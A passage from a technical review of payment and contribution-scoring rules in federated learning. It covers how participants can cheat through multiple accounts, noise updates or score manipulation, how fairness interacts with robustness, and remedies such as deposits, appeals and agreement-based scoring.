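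Qi and Zhu use an extended Shapley value that lets participants choose how much data to contribute. They find that it encourages participants to contribute all their data but also to split it across many accounts, which slows down training. The total amount of data stays the same, but updates from small accounts vary more, so the server needs more rounds to combine them. Qi and Zhu's theoretical upper limit on the number of rounds grows with the number of accounts to the power of three-quarters. If ten participants with 1,000 records each gave every record its own account, the limit would be about 178 times as high, though the real slowdown could be much smaller.

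There is some evidence that people use multiple accounts outside federated learning. Qi and Zhu cite a Business Insider report that marketplaces for AI training data had found several accounts controlled by one person. They also note that the competition site Kaggle allows only one account per participant, although bans on multiple accounts are hard to enforce at scale.

### Rules that resist copying

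Qi and Zhu's alternative pays each participant its leave-one-out score. In the example with batches, A earns 12 − 9 = 3 if it is honest. If it splits into two accounts, each earns 12 − 11 = 1, so A loses a third of its pay. But when everyone is honest, the payments total only 6 of the 12, which violates efficiency.

Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value but reduce it for data that resemble other participants' data:

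pay = Shapley value × e^(−λ × total similarity to the others)

Two identical datasets have a similarity of 1. The setting λ determines the size of the penalty, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that copying brings essentially no gain when λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. At that setting, each other account with identical data halves a participant's pay.

Another option, the Banzhaf value, averages what a participant adds to every group of the others, counting each group equally. The Shapley value instead averages over joining orders. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows that when extra data bring diminishing returns, a cheat's total Shapley pay rises with the number of copies they submit. The Banzhaf value, the leave-one-out score and a modified Shapley value all resist copying. The table applies four rules to the first example, in which A and B hold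 identical data worth 12.

| Rule | Honest pay of A and B | A after copying | B after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6 each | 8 | 4 |
| Shapley value with similarity penalty | 3 each | 2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 6 each | 6 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

The last three rules remove A's gain by giving up efficiency. Scaling the payments back up to a total of 12 would undo the protection, because each account would again get 4 under both the Banzhaf value and the similarity penalty.

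These rules also do little to protect B. "Resistant to copying" means only that the cheat doesn't gain. Under the Banzhaf value, A can halve B's pay without reducing its own. Under the similarity penalty, A gives up 1 to make B lose 2, which a bank might accept if B were a competitor.

The penalty also lowers payments to honest participants. Because their data are alike, A and B get 3 each instead of 6 even before anyone has cheated. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes the penalty as a heuristic. In federated learning, the penalty would be harder to apply than in a data market, because the server would have to judge similarity from updates instead of the data.

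Burnat and Davidson instead group submissions that look like copies and calculate contributions for the groups. In their tests on synthetic data, participants who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates earned 1.74 times their honest pay under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times under the grouped version. Deciding what counts as a copy is difficult. In the example, B's honest data look exactly like the data in A's second account. Grouping by similarity also can't detect a cheat who splits data across accounts without duplicating any, so the server needs evidence of who owns each account.

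Hospitals that sign a contract can provide such evidence easily, while users of an open platform often can't. The contract must still specify whether a hospital company with three sites counts as one participant or three, because the answer can change everyone's pay under the Shapley value.

### When noise earns more than training

Payment based on cosine scores has a different weakness, which Sendros and colleagues tested by training a small network on handwritten digits. The 30 participants had uneven data, and the server chose ten of them in each of 20 rounds. Of the five dishonest participants, two sent updates of zero, two sent random noise, and one resubmitted updates from five rounds earlier. The server multiplied each cosine score by 100 and replaced negative scores with zero.

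The study compared two ways of paying participants in tokens. Under the first, scores were public and participants received tokens in proportion to them. Under the second, scores were secret, and everyone who proved that their score was at least 50 received the same amount. Participants did this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

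| | Pay by score | Equal pay above a hidden threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest participants' share of rewards | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 0.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Inequality of honest participants' rewards (Gini index) | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Rounds in which nobody qualified | 0 | 1.3 |
| Rounds in which only dishonest participants qualified | 0 | 3.0 |

Dishonest participants made up 16.7% of the group. They earned less than an equal share under the first design and considerably more under the second. In the last four rounds of one run, only they qualified, and they collected all the tokens paid out.

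This happened because the server compares each update with an average that includes it. Random noise in a network with about 44,000 parameters is almost at right angles to everyone else's updates, so it resembles the average only through its own part of it. Its score is therefore approximately

cosine ≈ |Δᵢ| / (K × |Δ_avg|)

Here |Δᵢ| is the length of the noise update, K is the number of participants in the round, and |Δ_avg| is the length of the average update. The length of the noise update stays at about 2.1 throughout training. As the model improves, honest participants have less to change, so the average update becomes shorter and the score rises.

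| Round | Length of average update | Predicted cosine of noise | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Honest participants' scores fell over the same period, from an average of 72 in the first five rounds to 28 in the last five. Once the model has learned what the participants' data have in common, the small changes that remain probably depend more on each participant's own data and on chance, so they point in different directions. Noise also makes up more of the average. In round 20, one noise update contributed a component of length 0.21 to an average only 0.33 long, which pulled the average away from the honest updates and lowered their scores further.

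Sendros and colleagues blame the fixed threshold, but paying by score would not remove the flaw. In the last five rounds of the run they examined in detail, noise scored 49 on average, so the first design would have paid a participant sending noise about 1.7 times as much as an average honest one. The overall share was only 10.3% partly because noise earned little in the early rounds and zero updates never earned anything. Longer training could make that share much higher.

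Comparing each participant's update with the average of everyone else's would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't stop someone with two accounts. If both accounts sent the same noise, each would be compared with an average that included the other's copy. In the hidden-score design, the proofs were also not tied to the score the server had calculated, so a participant could in principle prove that a score of its own choosing was high enough.

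False identities raise a cheat's share under either design. Suppose there are n honest participants with an average score of Q_h, and a cheat runs k accounts that each score Q_s. If all of them pass the threshold, the cheat's share of the rewards is

pay by score: kQ_s / (nQ_h + kQ_s)

equal pay above the threshold: k / (n + k)

With 20 honest participants who average 75 and a cheat whose accounts score 50, the shares are as follows.

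| False accounts | Pay by score | Equal pay above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 33.3% |

Equal pay favours a cheating participant whenever its scores are below the honest average. But the participant gains far more from opening nine more accounts than from the choice of design.

### Free-riders who pass the checks

Free-riders can use better disguises than noise, and those who train honestly at first and then stop can also rely on their earlier record. Nakamura notes that an organisation might stop training because its computing budget has shrunk or a partner has become a competitor.

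In some of Nakamura's tests, participants who had stopped training resubmitted the last change in the shared model as their own update. On the digits, the detector that adds up evidence from all rounds had an F1 score of only about 0.20 against them. Using evidence from only the current round made no real difference, so the accumulated record was not the only problem. The copied changes came from real training by other participants, which makes them hard to recognise as fake.

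Nakamura's detector caught most such free-riders, but it tests only whether participants appear to have trained, so someone who trains properly on worthless data should pass. A participant who does no work and submits a copied update might still get a good contribution score, because another step in the model's last direction can sometimes improve the model. A federation that pays only for measured improvement has no clear reason to refuse that participant payment.

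### Raising one's own score or lowering a rival's

More sophisticated participants can manipulate the score itself. *ACE* (2024) describes an attack meant to make participants appear to contribute more than they do. It raised their scores under five scoring methods and on three datasets, without harming the final model. None of the six countermeasures tested was effective.

Rules that resist copying are still vulnerable to other kinds of cheating. According to Burnat and Davidson, research on "data overvaluation" shows participants can exaggerate the apparent value of their data under the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out scoring. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this problem.

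Pejo and colleagues tested their two attacks, one targeting the attacker's own score and the other a rival's. They used five participants, plain averaging, and two scoring methods, GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out.

Both attacks required the attacker to know the other participants' updates before the server combined them. The attacker also needed the server's entire test set to raise its own score, but only 1–3% of it to lower a rival's. An ordinary participant would rarely have this much information, but one that also runs the server might.

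With census records, attackers who targeted their own GTG-Shapley score in a single round raised it by the following average amounts.

| Round attacked | Similar data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160% | 68% |
| 3 | 103% | 58% |
| 4 | 76% | 54% |

The increases varied widely between repeats, especially with uneven data, but nearly all were statistically significant. Leave-one-out scores often rose by a larger percentage because they started close to zero. When participants had similar data, a higher GTG-Shapley score for the attacker often came with lower scores for the others, who could then lose pay even though their own data and updates were unchanged.

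Lowering a rival's score was less reliable. Most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance when census records were divided evenly, but they were significant when the data were uneven. Pejo and colleagues conclude that participants with unusual data are easier to single out, which would put a hospital with rare patients at particular risk. The results are mixed, however. An attack in round 2 lowered the rival's leave-one-out score by 2% with similar census data and by 165%, to below zero, with uneven data. On clothing images, the GTG-Shapley score fell more in absolute terms with uneven data but by a smaller percentage, 12% instead of 31%.

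The attacker's score always fell by more than its rival's. An attacker therefore has little reason to use the attack to earn more from the federation, though a competitor might use it to drive the rival out. Repeating the attack over several rounds also made the model visibly worse, so ordinary monitoring of the model's error should detect it.

### Gaming or real improvement?

The attack that raises the attacker's own score is harder to judge, because it can also improve the model. Updates score higher when they reduce the error on the test data, so an update designed to get a high score tends to reduce that error. Pejo and colleagues question whether this is an attack and argue that the participant deserves the higher score.

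This isn't convincing without evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases. Pejo and colleagues report no check on separate data. The attacker in their experiment had the whole test set, and a good result on questions known in advance is a poor guide to performance on others. Even if the model did improve, some of the improvement could come from the server's test data, in which case the federation would be paying the attacker for information it already had.

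*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a clearer distinction. A participant is gaming the system if its behaviour raises the measured score but doesn't increase the model's real benefit. Suppose a hospital's update raises accuracy on the test set from 80% to 84%. The hospital has improved the model if accuracy on future patients rises from 80% to 83%, but has gamed the test if that accuracy stays at 80% or falls. This definition doesn't depend on the participant's intentions or on how unusual its method was.

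They measure the damage by the "price of gaming", the share of the possible benefit that gaming destroys:

price of gaming = (benefit with honest behaviour − benefit with gaming) / benefit with honest behaviour

If the benefit is accuracy on future patients, and gaming lowers it from 80% to 76%, then 5% of the benefit is lost. The server can't observe this benefit directly when it pays participants. Kim and colleagues recommend combining public tests with private ones and auditing some participants. Private tests make it harder to prepare for specific questions, but both test sets can still leave out some kinds of patients.

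Penalties also need care, because a fine that deters gaming can discourage useful cooperation between participants. Suppose gaming brings a hospital an extra 6, and audits flag 60% of gaming but also 10% of honest work. Gaming then raises the chance of a fine by 50 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 12 to make gaming unprofitable. Now suppose two clinics could each gain 3 by cooperating in a way that also improves the model, but audits flag 30% of such cooperation. Cooperating raises their chance of a fine by 20 percentage points, so it benefits them only if the fine is below 15. Any fine between 12 and 15 therefore deters gaming without discouraging the clinics from cooperating.

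Kim and colleagues argue that the fine needed to stop gaming is never high enough to stop useful cooperation. Their assumptions don't guarantee this. If audits flagged 40% of the clinics' cooperation instead of 30%, the clinics would stop cooperating once the fine exceeded 10, but gaming would remain profitable until the fine reached 12. No fine could then stop gaming and preserve cooperation, so the federation would need audits that can tell the two apart.

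## Does equal accuracy for participants make attacks easier?

Many papers that report a conflict between fairness and robustness study equal-accuracy fairness, the principle that the shared model should work about equally well for every participant, rather than fair payment. A model that is correct for 90% of hospital A's patients but 60% of hospital C's is unfair in this sense, whatever the two hospitals contributed or earned. Contribution fairness could allow or even require that gap, so evidence about one principle may not apply to the other.

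### More influence for participants with high loss

A common way to equalise accuracy is q-fair learning, which Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapted from methods for sharing capacity in wireless networks. A participant's loss measures how wrong the model is on that participant's data. Ordinary training minimises the weighted average of the losses, while q-fair learning minimises

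(p₁·F₁^(q+1) + p₂·F₂^(q+1) + … + p_K·F_K^(q+1)) / (q + 1)

Here F₁ is the loss of participant 1, p₁ is its ordinary weight, such as its share of the data, and q determines how much equality matters. If q is 0, this is the ordinary average. If q is very large, the participant with the highest loss dominates.

Suppose A and C have equal ordinary weights. One model gives them losses of 0.5 and 1.5, and another gives both a loss of 1.1. The first model ranks better under ordinary training because its average loss is lower, at 1.0. With q at 1, the formula gives 0.625 for the first model and 0.605 for the second, so the second ranks better under q-fair learning.

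The method does this by multiplying each update by the participant's loss raised to the power q. If A's and C's updates are equally long before this multiplication, their influence under the first model is as follows.

| q | A's influence | C's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues reduced the variance in participants' accuracy by an average of 45% across four datasets, with almost no change in average accuracy. On data from vehicle sensors, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.9% for the tenth of participants with the lowest accuracy, and fell by less than two percentage points for the tenth with the highest.

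In their procedure, participants calculate their own losses and scale their own updates. A dishonest participant with a loss of 0.5 could claim a loss of 1.5 and, with q at 2, raise its influence from 50% to 90%. It could also train on wrong labels, which the shared model will fit badly, and then truthfully report a high loss. A hospital might exaggerate its loss without intending sabotage, to get a model that suits its own patients.

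Unlike q-fair learning, robust aggregation tends to reduce the influence of participants with high loss, because they often send unusual updates. The median or Krum could give hospital C almost no influence in a round where q-fair learning would give it 90%.

### Ditto's personal models

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, gave the first clear account of this tension. They trace it to uneven data, because a single model has to serve participants with different needs. Their method, also called Ditto, trains a shared model w in the usual way but lets each participant k keep a personal model vₖ, which minimises

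Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2)·|vₖ − w|²

The second term keeps the personal model close to the shared one. If λ is 0, the participant trains alone, and if λ is very large, it uses the shared model.

In the simplest case, each participant estimates a single number. Suppose C's estimate from its own data is 1.0 and the shared value is 2.0. With λ at 1, C's personal value is halfway between them, at 1.5. An attack that moves the shared value by 1 then moves C's by 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the same attack would move C's value by only 0.09, but C would also learn less from honest participants.

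For a class of linear problems, Li, Hu and colleagues prove that one value of λ gives honest participants both the lowest average error and the smallest variance in error:

λ* = (σ²/n) · K / [Kτ² + K_a(τ_a² − τ²)/(K − 1)]

Here σ² is the noise in the data, n is the number of examples per participant, K is the number of participants and K_a is the number of attackers. The variances τ² and τ_a² measure how widely the true values differ among honest participants and among attackers. The table shows the simplest case, with ten participants and σ²/n = τ² = 1.

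| | Best λ | Average squared error | Variance of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 1 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Three attackers, τ_a² = 31 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Training alone would give an average squared error of 1. More or stronger attackers increase both the error and its variance. The paper describes this as "a fundamental tradeoff between fairness and robustness", which is misleading because the same λ is best for both measures, so nobody has to give up one aim to achieve the other.

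*The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a small experiment. As participants' data became more different, fairness and robustness both declined, sometimes much faster than accuracy. Differences in data can therefore reduce both fairness and robustness even when neither aim interferes with the other.

Ditto's experiments give better evidence of a real conflict when everyone shares one model. In the main test, 500 participants each had five of ten classes of clothing images, and the attackers trained on random labels. The equal-accuracy method was TERM, a successor to q-fair learning that also favours high losses. These are the average accuracies of the honest participants:

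| Method | No attackers | 20% attackers | 50% attackers | 80% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.1% | 89.7% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| TERM | 90.9% | 75.1% | 63.7% | 54.7% |
| Training alone | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Ditto | 94.3% | 94.4% | 93.7% | 90.7% |

Without attackers, TERM, a method meant to equalise accuracy across participants, reduced the standard deviation of their accuracy only from 8 to 7 points. With 20% attackers, the standard deviation was 12 points under TERM and 8 under plain averaging. Some robust rules protected average accuracy but left larger gaps between participants, and the others failed to protect the model.

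Ditto's personal models did best in all these tests. But when half the participants were attackers who enlarged their updates, honest participants reached slightly lower accuracy with Ditto (87.3%) than by training alone (87.6%). The experiments also assumed that participants could tell whether an attack was strong, which helped them choose λ.

### One setting that favours equality or robustness

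TERM's formula shows how directly the two aims can conflict. It replaces the average loss with

tilted loss = (1/t) · ln(average of e^(t × loss))

Suppose two participants have losses of 1 and 3. The participant with the higher loss gets 88% of the influence when t is 1 and 12% when t is −1. A positive t therefore helps participants the model serves badly, while a negative t protects the model from participants with bad data.

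In *FedTilt*, Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025) apply this formula at three levels: when the server combines models, between the classes in a participant's data, and between the examples in each class. They argue that no combination of settings gives the best equality and the best robustness at once. But a federation can use positive values at one level and negative values at another. For clothing images with corrupted pixels, they chose settings that gave more weight to the hardest examples within each class but less to the classes with the highest losses.

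Zhang and colleagues also found that Ditto did badly when they corrupted 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images in every round.

| Method | Digits | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.6% | 95.8% | 81.7% |
| Ditto | 99.0% | 34.8% | 52.7% |
| FedTilt | 98.5% | 96.0% | 82.0% |

This may be partly because personal models protect participants from other people's bad data, but not from their own. Unstable training may also be a cause. In a related test with noisy photographs, Ditto's loss was still unstable after 10,000 rounds, whereas FedTilt had settled within 1,000.

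FedTilt's advantage over plain averaging on the last two datasets is too small to mean much. Plain averaging even did better on the corrupted clothing images than on the clean ones, where it reached 93.7%. These tests also used random faults, so they don't show how FedTilt would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

### FUSE and honest participants with high loss

Personal models don't help a federation that needs one shared model. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect attackers in q-fair learning without removing the honest participants with high losses, whom q-fair learning is meant to help. The server receives only the scaled update, and a long update can come from one of these participants or from an attacker who enlarged it, so rejecting all long updates would exclude both.

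FUSE therefore also estimates how much each class contributes to an update. The server uses 20 trusted examples of each class to calculate the update that class would produce. It then tries to rebuild every participant's update as a mixture of these class updates. The amounts in the mixture cannot be negative, because a participant cannot have a negative number of examples of a class.

Suppose the class updates are (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs. An honest participant with as many cats as dogs and a loss of 2 would send (1, 1) when q is 1. The server can rebuild this exactly by using an amount of 1 of each class update, for a total of 2. An attacker who sends (−1, −1) fails because no mixture of the class updates comes close, and one who sends (10, 10) fails because the amounts add up to 20, far above the typical total. FUSE first rejects updates with excessive totals, then those it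 can rebuild least accurately, up to a fixed number.

Sun and colleagues tested FUSE with ten honest participants and four attackers in each round, using seven attacks and four datasets. When each method faced the attack that harmed it most, FUSE was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, its lowest accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for the next-best method.

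They also counted which updates each defence rejected in the first 300 rounds, since accuracy figures don't show this. H-nobs is an earlier defence that rejects long updates, and BOBA uses class mixtures but doesn't allow for q-fair scaling. "High-loss" updates are the 20% of honest updates with the highest losses.

| Data | Defence | High-loss honest updates rejected | Attackers' updates rejected |
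|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | H-nobs | 35.0% | 63.3% |
| Photographs | BOBA | 0.3% | 27.1% |
| Photographs | FUSE | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| News articles | H-nobs | 22.2% | 68.6% |
| News articles | BOBA | 0.0% | 29.7% |
| News articles | FUSE | 9.7% | 85.7% |

FUSE's averages for news articles obscure its complete failure against one of the seven attacks. When attackers kept their updates within the normal spread of honest ones, FUSE rejected none of the attackers' updates but 68% of the high-loss honest updates. Under the other six attacks, it rejected every attacker and no high-loss honest participant.

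Sun and colleagues also designed an attack against FUSE in which the attackers sent plausible mixtures of class updates with plausible totals. This reduced final accuracy on the photographs from 82.4% to 65.6%. Another attack made training collapse on all three image datasets. For images, FUSE checks only the network's final layer, so the attackers imitated honest participants in that layer and reversed the rest of the update.

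The fixed number of rejections is also a problem when there are no attackers, because a server that expects four still rejects four of the ten honest participants in every round. On the three image datasets, the high-loss participants then kept only 53% to 79% of their intended influence. Accuracy changed by less than three points, so a server operator who watched only accuracy would hardly notice the loss of influence.

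Even if the server guesses the number of attackers correctly, FUSE's guarantees still assume that participants differ only in their mix of classes and that trusted examples cover those classes. These assumptions may not hold for a hospital that treats a rare disease.

### When a badly set learning rate looks like a conflict

*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a technical mistake can look like a fundamental conflict. Ten participants trained a detector of network attacks. They added noise to their updates for privacy, and the server combined the updates by taking a median. Fairness here meant similar detection rates for different types of network attack, measured by dividing the lowest rate by the highest.

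The study first used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every level of privacy noise. With the strongest noise, the detector missed almost all the rare attacks, and its F1 score was only 0.007. Smaller steps under strong noise raised the score to 0.738, so the first result doesn't prove that privacy and robustness rule out fairness.

The fairness ratio remained low, at 0.205, compared with 0.750 without privacy noise. Tory and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the noise. These tests all used the median, so they cannot show how much robust aggregation added. The evidence on the rarest type of attack is also very weak, because the 20% detection rate comes from detecting one example out of five.

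The ratio itself can also be misleading. For the same detector under the strongest noise, it rose from 0.205 to 0.408 when 40% of participants reversed their labels. The attackers probably did not make the detector fairer in any useful sense, and the ratio also rises when the best-detected category gets worse.

A study that claims a trade-off should therefore tune each method separately and test it at several strengths. Ditto's evidence against TERM is more convincing in this respect. Li, Hu and colleagues tested TERM at three strengths, and accuracy under attack fell further as the emphasis on equality increased.

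### What applies to payment

Honest but unusual participants are just as hard to recognise when deciding payment, as hospital C's reduced pay in the earlier examples showed. Federations that pay participants could therefore adopt FUSE's check and count how many of each participant's updates a defence rejects.

Relying on self-reported figures is also dangerous when setting payments. If a federation divided 20 units of money between two participants according to their q-fair influence, the false claim in the earlier example would raise the dishonest participant's pay from 10 to 18.

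TERM's losses under attack are weak evidence about contribution-based pay, because TERM gives more influence to participants the model serves badly, including those with wrong labels. A sound contribution score gives more money to participants who improve the model, so wrong labels should reduce pay. The server can also divide the money after training without changing the model, so paying contributors more need not give attackers more influence. Fair pay and protection against attacks become connected again if the server uses the same number to set both pay and influence.

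Ditto's solution doesn't work for payment either, because giving A a larger share of a fixed sum leaves less for the others, whereas A's personal model can improve without making C's worse.

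## Can a payment rule be both fair and hard to cheat?

Much of the conflict arises when a server uses the same number to decide whom to trust and how much to pay them. An obvious remedy is to use one test to decide who may take part, and then pay everyone who passes based only on their contribution.

### Separating admission from pay

When the server multiplied contributions by reliability ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, hospital C's pay fell from 6 to 3.85. If all three hospitals instead pass an admission test and the ratings don't affect pay, they receive their Shapley values of 7, 7 and 6. The test should check for signs of misconduct that don't depend on a hospital's patients, such as a false identity or a copied update. Nakamura's detector checks for copying. A test for unusual updates would still be unfair to hospitals with unusual patients, because it could exclude them instead of reducing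 their pay.

The drawback is that mistakes cause larger losses. C loses 2.15 for certain under the reliability weight, but all 6 if the test wrongly excludes it. C is therefore better off on average with the admission test only if the chance of wrongful exclusion is below 36%. Admission tests also don't stop a participant from passing and then manipulating its contribution score, so the score has to be hard to manipulate too.

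### Comparing each update with the others' average

Cosine scores can reward random noise when the average includes the participant's own update. Leaving that update out takes little computation and lowers the score for noise to about zero.

The repaired score, which compares each hospital's update with the combined update of the others, also leaves C with nothing. In the example where C's update was at right angles to A's and B's, the original scores of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45 would divide a payment of 20 into 8, 8 and 4. With the repaired score, A and B score 0.71 and C scores 0, so the payments become 10, 10 and 0. If a fourth hospital treated the same disease as C, all four would score 0.45. A hospital is therefore paid for rare data only when another hospital has them too. The repaired score may be useful for detecting noise, but a server that bases payments on it needs another way to tell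 C from a free-rider.

### Deposits, delayed payment and appeals

A reliability weight can reduce pay for many rounds after a single suspicion. A deposit limits the penalty to a known sum and ties it to a specific accusation. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) describes a scheme in which participants put up a bond and lose it if somebody successfully disputes their output within a set period. The rest of the reward depends on the quality of the output and the computing it required.

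Deposits work much better with appeals. In an earlier example, the server flagged 80% of C's dishonest updates but also 70% of its honest ones, so deterring C took a penalty of 75, and C lost an average of 52.5 per honest round. Suppose C can appeal, and auditors clear 95% of its flagged honest updates but none of the dishonest ones. C then loses its deposit in only 3.5% of honest rounds. A deposit of 9.8 now deters cheating as strongly as the penalty of 75, and C's average loss per honest round falls to 0.34.

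C would still have to appeal in 70% of rounds. If each appeal costs 1, appeals reduce its pay by an average of 0.7 per round, unless the accuser pays when an appeal succeeds. An auditor who has confirmed that C's patients are unusual could exempt it from the same accusation in later rounds. Crucible Labs' procedure for alleged exploits on Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI work, puts the burden of proof on the accuser. But once the operator confirms an exploit and pauses registration, nobody, including honest participants, is paid until the problem is fixed.

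The deposit can be small if checks are reliable. *SEDULity* (2025) describes a blockchain on which participants earn rewards by training models, and a verifier repeats a few stages of the training. If each check exposes a faked stage with probability κ, a run that is faked throughout passes α checks with probability (1 − κ)^α. To make faking unprofitable, the penalty must be at least

(1 − κ)^α / [1 − (1 − κ)^α]

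times the reward. With κ at 50%, a penalty of a third of the reward is enough for two checks, and a seventh is enough for three. Hospital C should pass as easily as A, because the check concerns the training and not the patients. But the verifier needs the same data to repeat a stage, so a hospital would have to let an auditor work on its premises.

The validators who check other participants may also cheat. In *DICE* (2026), a scheme for federated learning without a central server, validators who cause false disputes lose part of their deposit. The loss is always greater than the most that they and their accomplices could gain.

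Deposits can exclude a small clinic that has no money to spare. The server could instead hold back pay until the period for disputes has ended. If C earns 6 per round, two rounds of withheld pay put 12 at stake, more than the 9.8 it needs to risk. Waiting for the money is also a burden, but C doesn't have to raise any. There is little evidence on how such penalties work in practice. *MAGNET* (2026), for example, implements graded deposit losses and tests the software, but not with participants who try to cheat.

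### The Banzhaf value and noisy scores

A federation with good admission tests and appeals still has to divide the money, and contribution scores can vary considerably between runs. Wang and Jia (2023), in *Data Banzhaf*, recommend the Banzhaf value for this reason. They prove that it tolerates larger errors in measured model values than any other rule in a family that includes the Shapley value and leave-one-out scores before two participants can swap places in the ranking.

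The Shapley value is more sensitive to measurement errors than the Banzhaf value because it relies heavily on a few groups. With ten participants, what a participant adds to the empty group and what it adds to the other nine each get a tenth of the weight in its score. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to all 512 groups that the other nine can form. If every group's measured value has an independent error of about 1 point, the resulting error is about 0.22 points in a Shapley value and 0.06 in a Banzhaf value.

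For A, B and C, the two rules give the same payments of 7, 7 and 6, because the example contains only overlaps and gains between pairs. The rules differ when more than two participants overlap. Suppose ten hospitals hold identical data worth 12. The Shapley value pays each of them 1.2. Under the Banzhaf value, each hospital gets only 0.02, because it adds value to just the empty group out of the 512 possible groups of the other nine. All ten together get 0.23 of the 12. The error of 0.06 is larger than each hospital's payment.

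The Banzhaf value therefore protects against noise and copying but pays honest participants less if their data are common, while C's rare data keep their value. Rescaling the payments to total 12 would help the ten hospitals but undo the protection against copying.

### Paying for agreement between reports

Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA), which Witt and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs no test data with correct answers. It pays participants for agreeing with one another more often than they would by chance:

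1. Each participant trains and sends its update. The server looks only at whether each parameter went up or down.
2. The server pairs the participant with one or more randomly chosen peers.
3. It picks some parameters at random and gives the participant 1 point for each one that moved in the same direction in both updates.
4. For each of these parameters, it also compares the participant's direction at a second parameter with the peer's direction at a third, and deducts 1 point if they match.
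5. The score is the average result over the chosen parameters and peers.

Suppose two honest hospitals agree on the direction of change for 70% of the parameters, and half of all changes are upwards. They match by chance in 50% of the unrelated comparisons, so each scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A free-rider who sends random directions matches half the time in both kinds of comparison and scores 0. So does one who reports "up" everywhere, which is why the rule subtracts chance matches. A saboteur who reverses every direction matches only 30% of the time and scores −0.2. An older method, Correlated Agreement, would pay the saboteur in full because it rewards any consistent relationship between reports, even a reversed one.

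A second version of KFCA compares the labels that participants' models predict for a shared set of examples, so it still needs examples but not their correct labels.

Witt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, participants earn the highest expected reward by working and reporting honestly. With two possible reports, each participant must be right more often than wrong, and fewer than half may be dishonest. With more possible reports, the maximum share of dishonest participants depends on the kinds of errors participants make. The proof also assumes that participants care only about their average pay minus their costs, and that their errors are independent.

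The assumption that matters most for C is that there is one right answer for everybody. For model updates, this means that each parameter has one best direction. If C's patients call for a different direction, KFCA counts the difference as an error. When up and down are equally common, the assumptions imply that a participant's expected score with a given peer is

½ × (1 − 2a) × (1 − 2b)

where a and b are the two error rates. Suppose A and B are wrong about 20% of the parameters and C about 40%. A and B score 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with C. Averaged over both peers, the scores are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06, which divides 20 into 8, 8 and 4. C again earns less than its Shapley value of 6, and if its error rate reached 50% it would earn nothing.

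Witt and colleagues acknowledge that if one participant has only examples of class A and another has only examples of class B, their scores fall to zero. They call this correct, because participants without overlapping knowledge can't confirm each other's work. That is a good reason for the mechanism not to certify C's work, but it doesn't show that C's data are worthless. A federation could use KFCA for hospitals with similar patients and pay to audit the others.

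Attackers can also reduce honest participants' pay without earning anything themselves. If 30% of participants reverse their reports, the expected score of the honest ones falls by 60%.

The rule is also vulnerable to false identities. If one person runs two accounts that send the same update, the accounts agree completely whenever the server pairs them, so they score 0.5 with each other, while an honest pair like A and B would score 0.18. Witt and colleagues' draft of a blockchain version has participants commit to their reports before anyone reveals them. This prevents participants from copying strangers, but not from copying their own second account. The draft also allows deposits or vetted membership. Tests against false identities have not yet been done.

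The main experiments trained small add-on modules for language models in four fields: general language, finance, medicine and programming. Two participants trained in each of ten rounds. The rewards in each field were as follows.

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest training | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Honest directions for 75% of parameters, random for the rest | About half the honest reward |
| Zero update or random noise | About 0 |
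| Reversed update | −0.46 to −0.37 |

Participants who resubmitted old updates earned less the older the updates were. These results support the claim that cheating doesn't pay, at least for the attacks tested. But every participant had an equal, randomly drawn share of the data, so the tests can't show how KFCA treats participants with unusual data.

A smaller test did use uneven data. Five participants held very different mixes of handwritten digits, and honest work still earned 0.039 while dishonest reports earned −0.039. The required pattern of agreement held for every pair. KFCA can therefore work with considerably uneven data, but the reward for honesty becomes small, and a participant with high training costs might decide the reward isn't worth the effort.

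### MELLODDY's private model parts

The large MELLODDY consortium, which ended in 2022, let ten drug companies train models together without ranking them. The models predicted how molecules behave in laboratory tests. The companies shared the main part of a neural network, and each kept a private final part for its own tests. Cryptography revealed only the sum of the companies' updates, which also ruled out most methods of scoring each company's contribution. Every company received the same shared part, regardless of how much its data had contributed.

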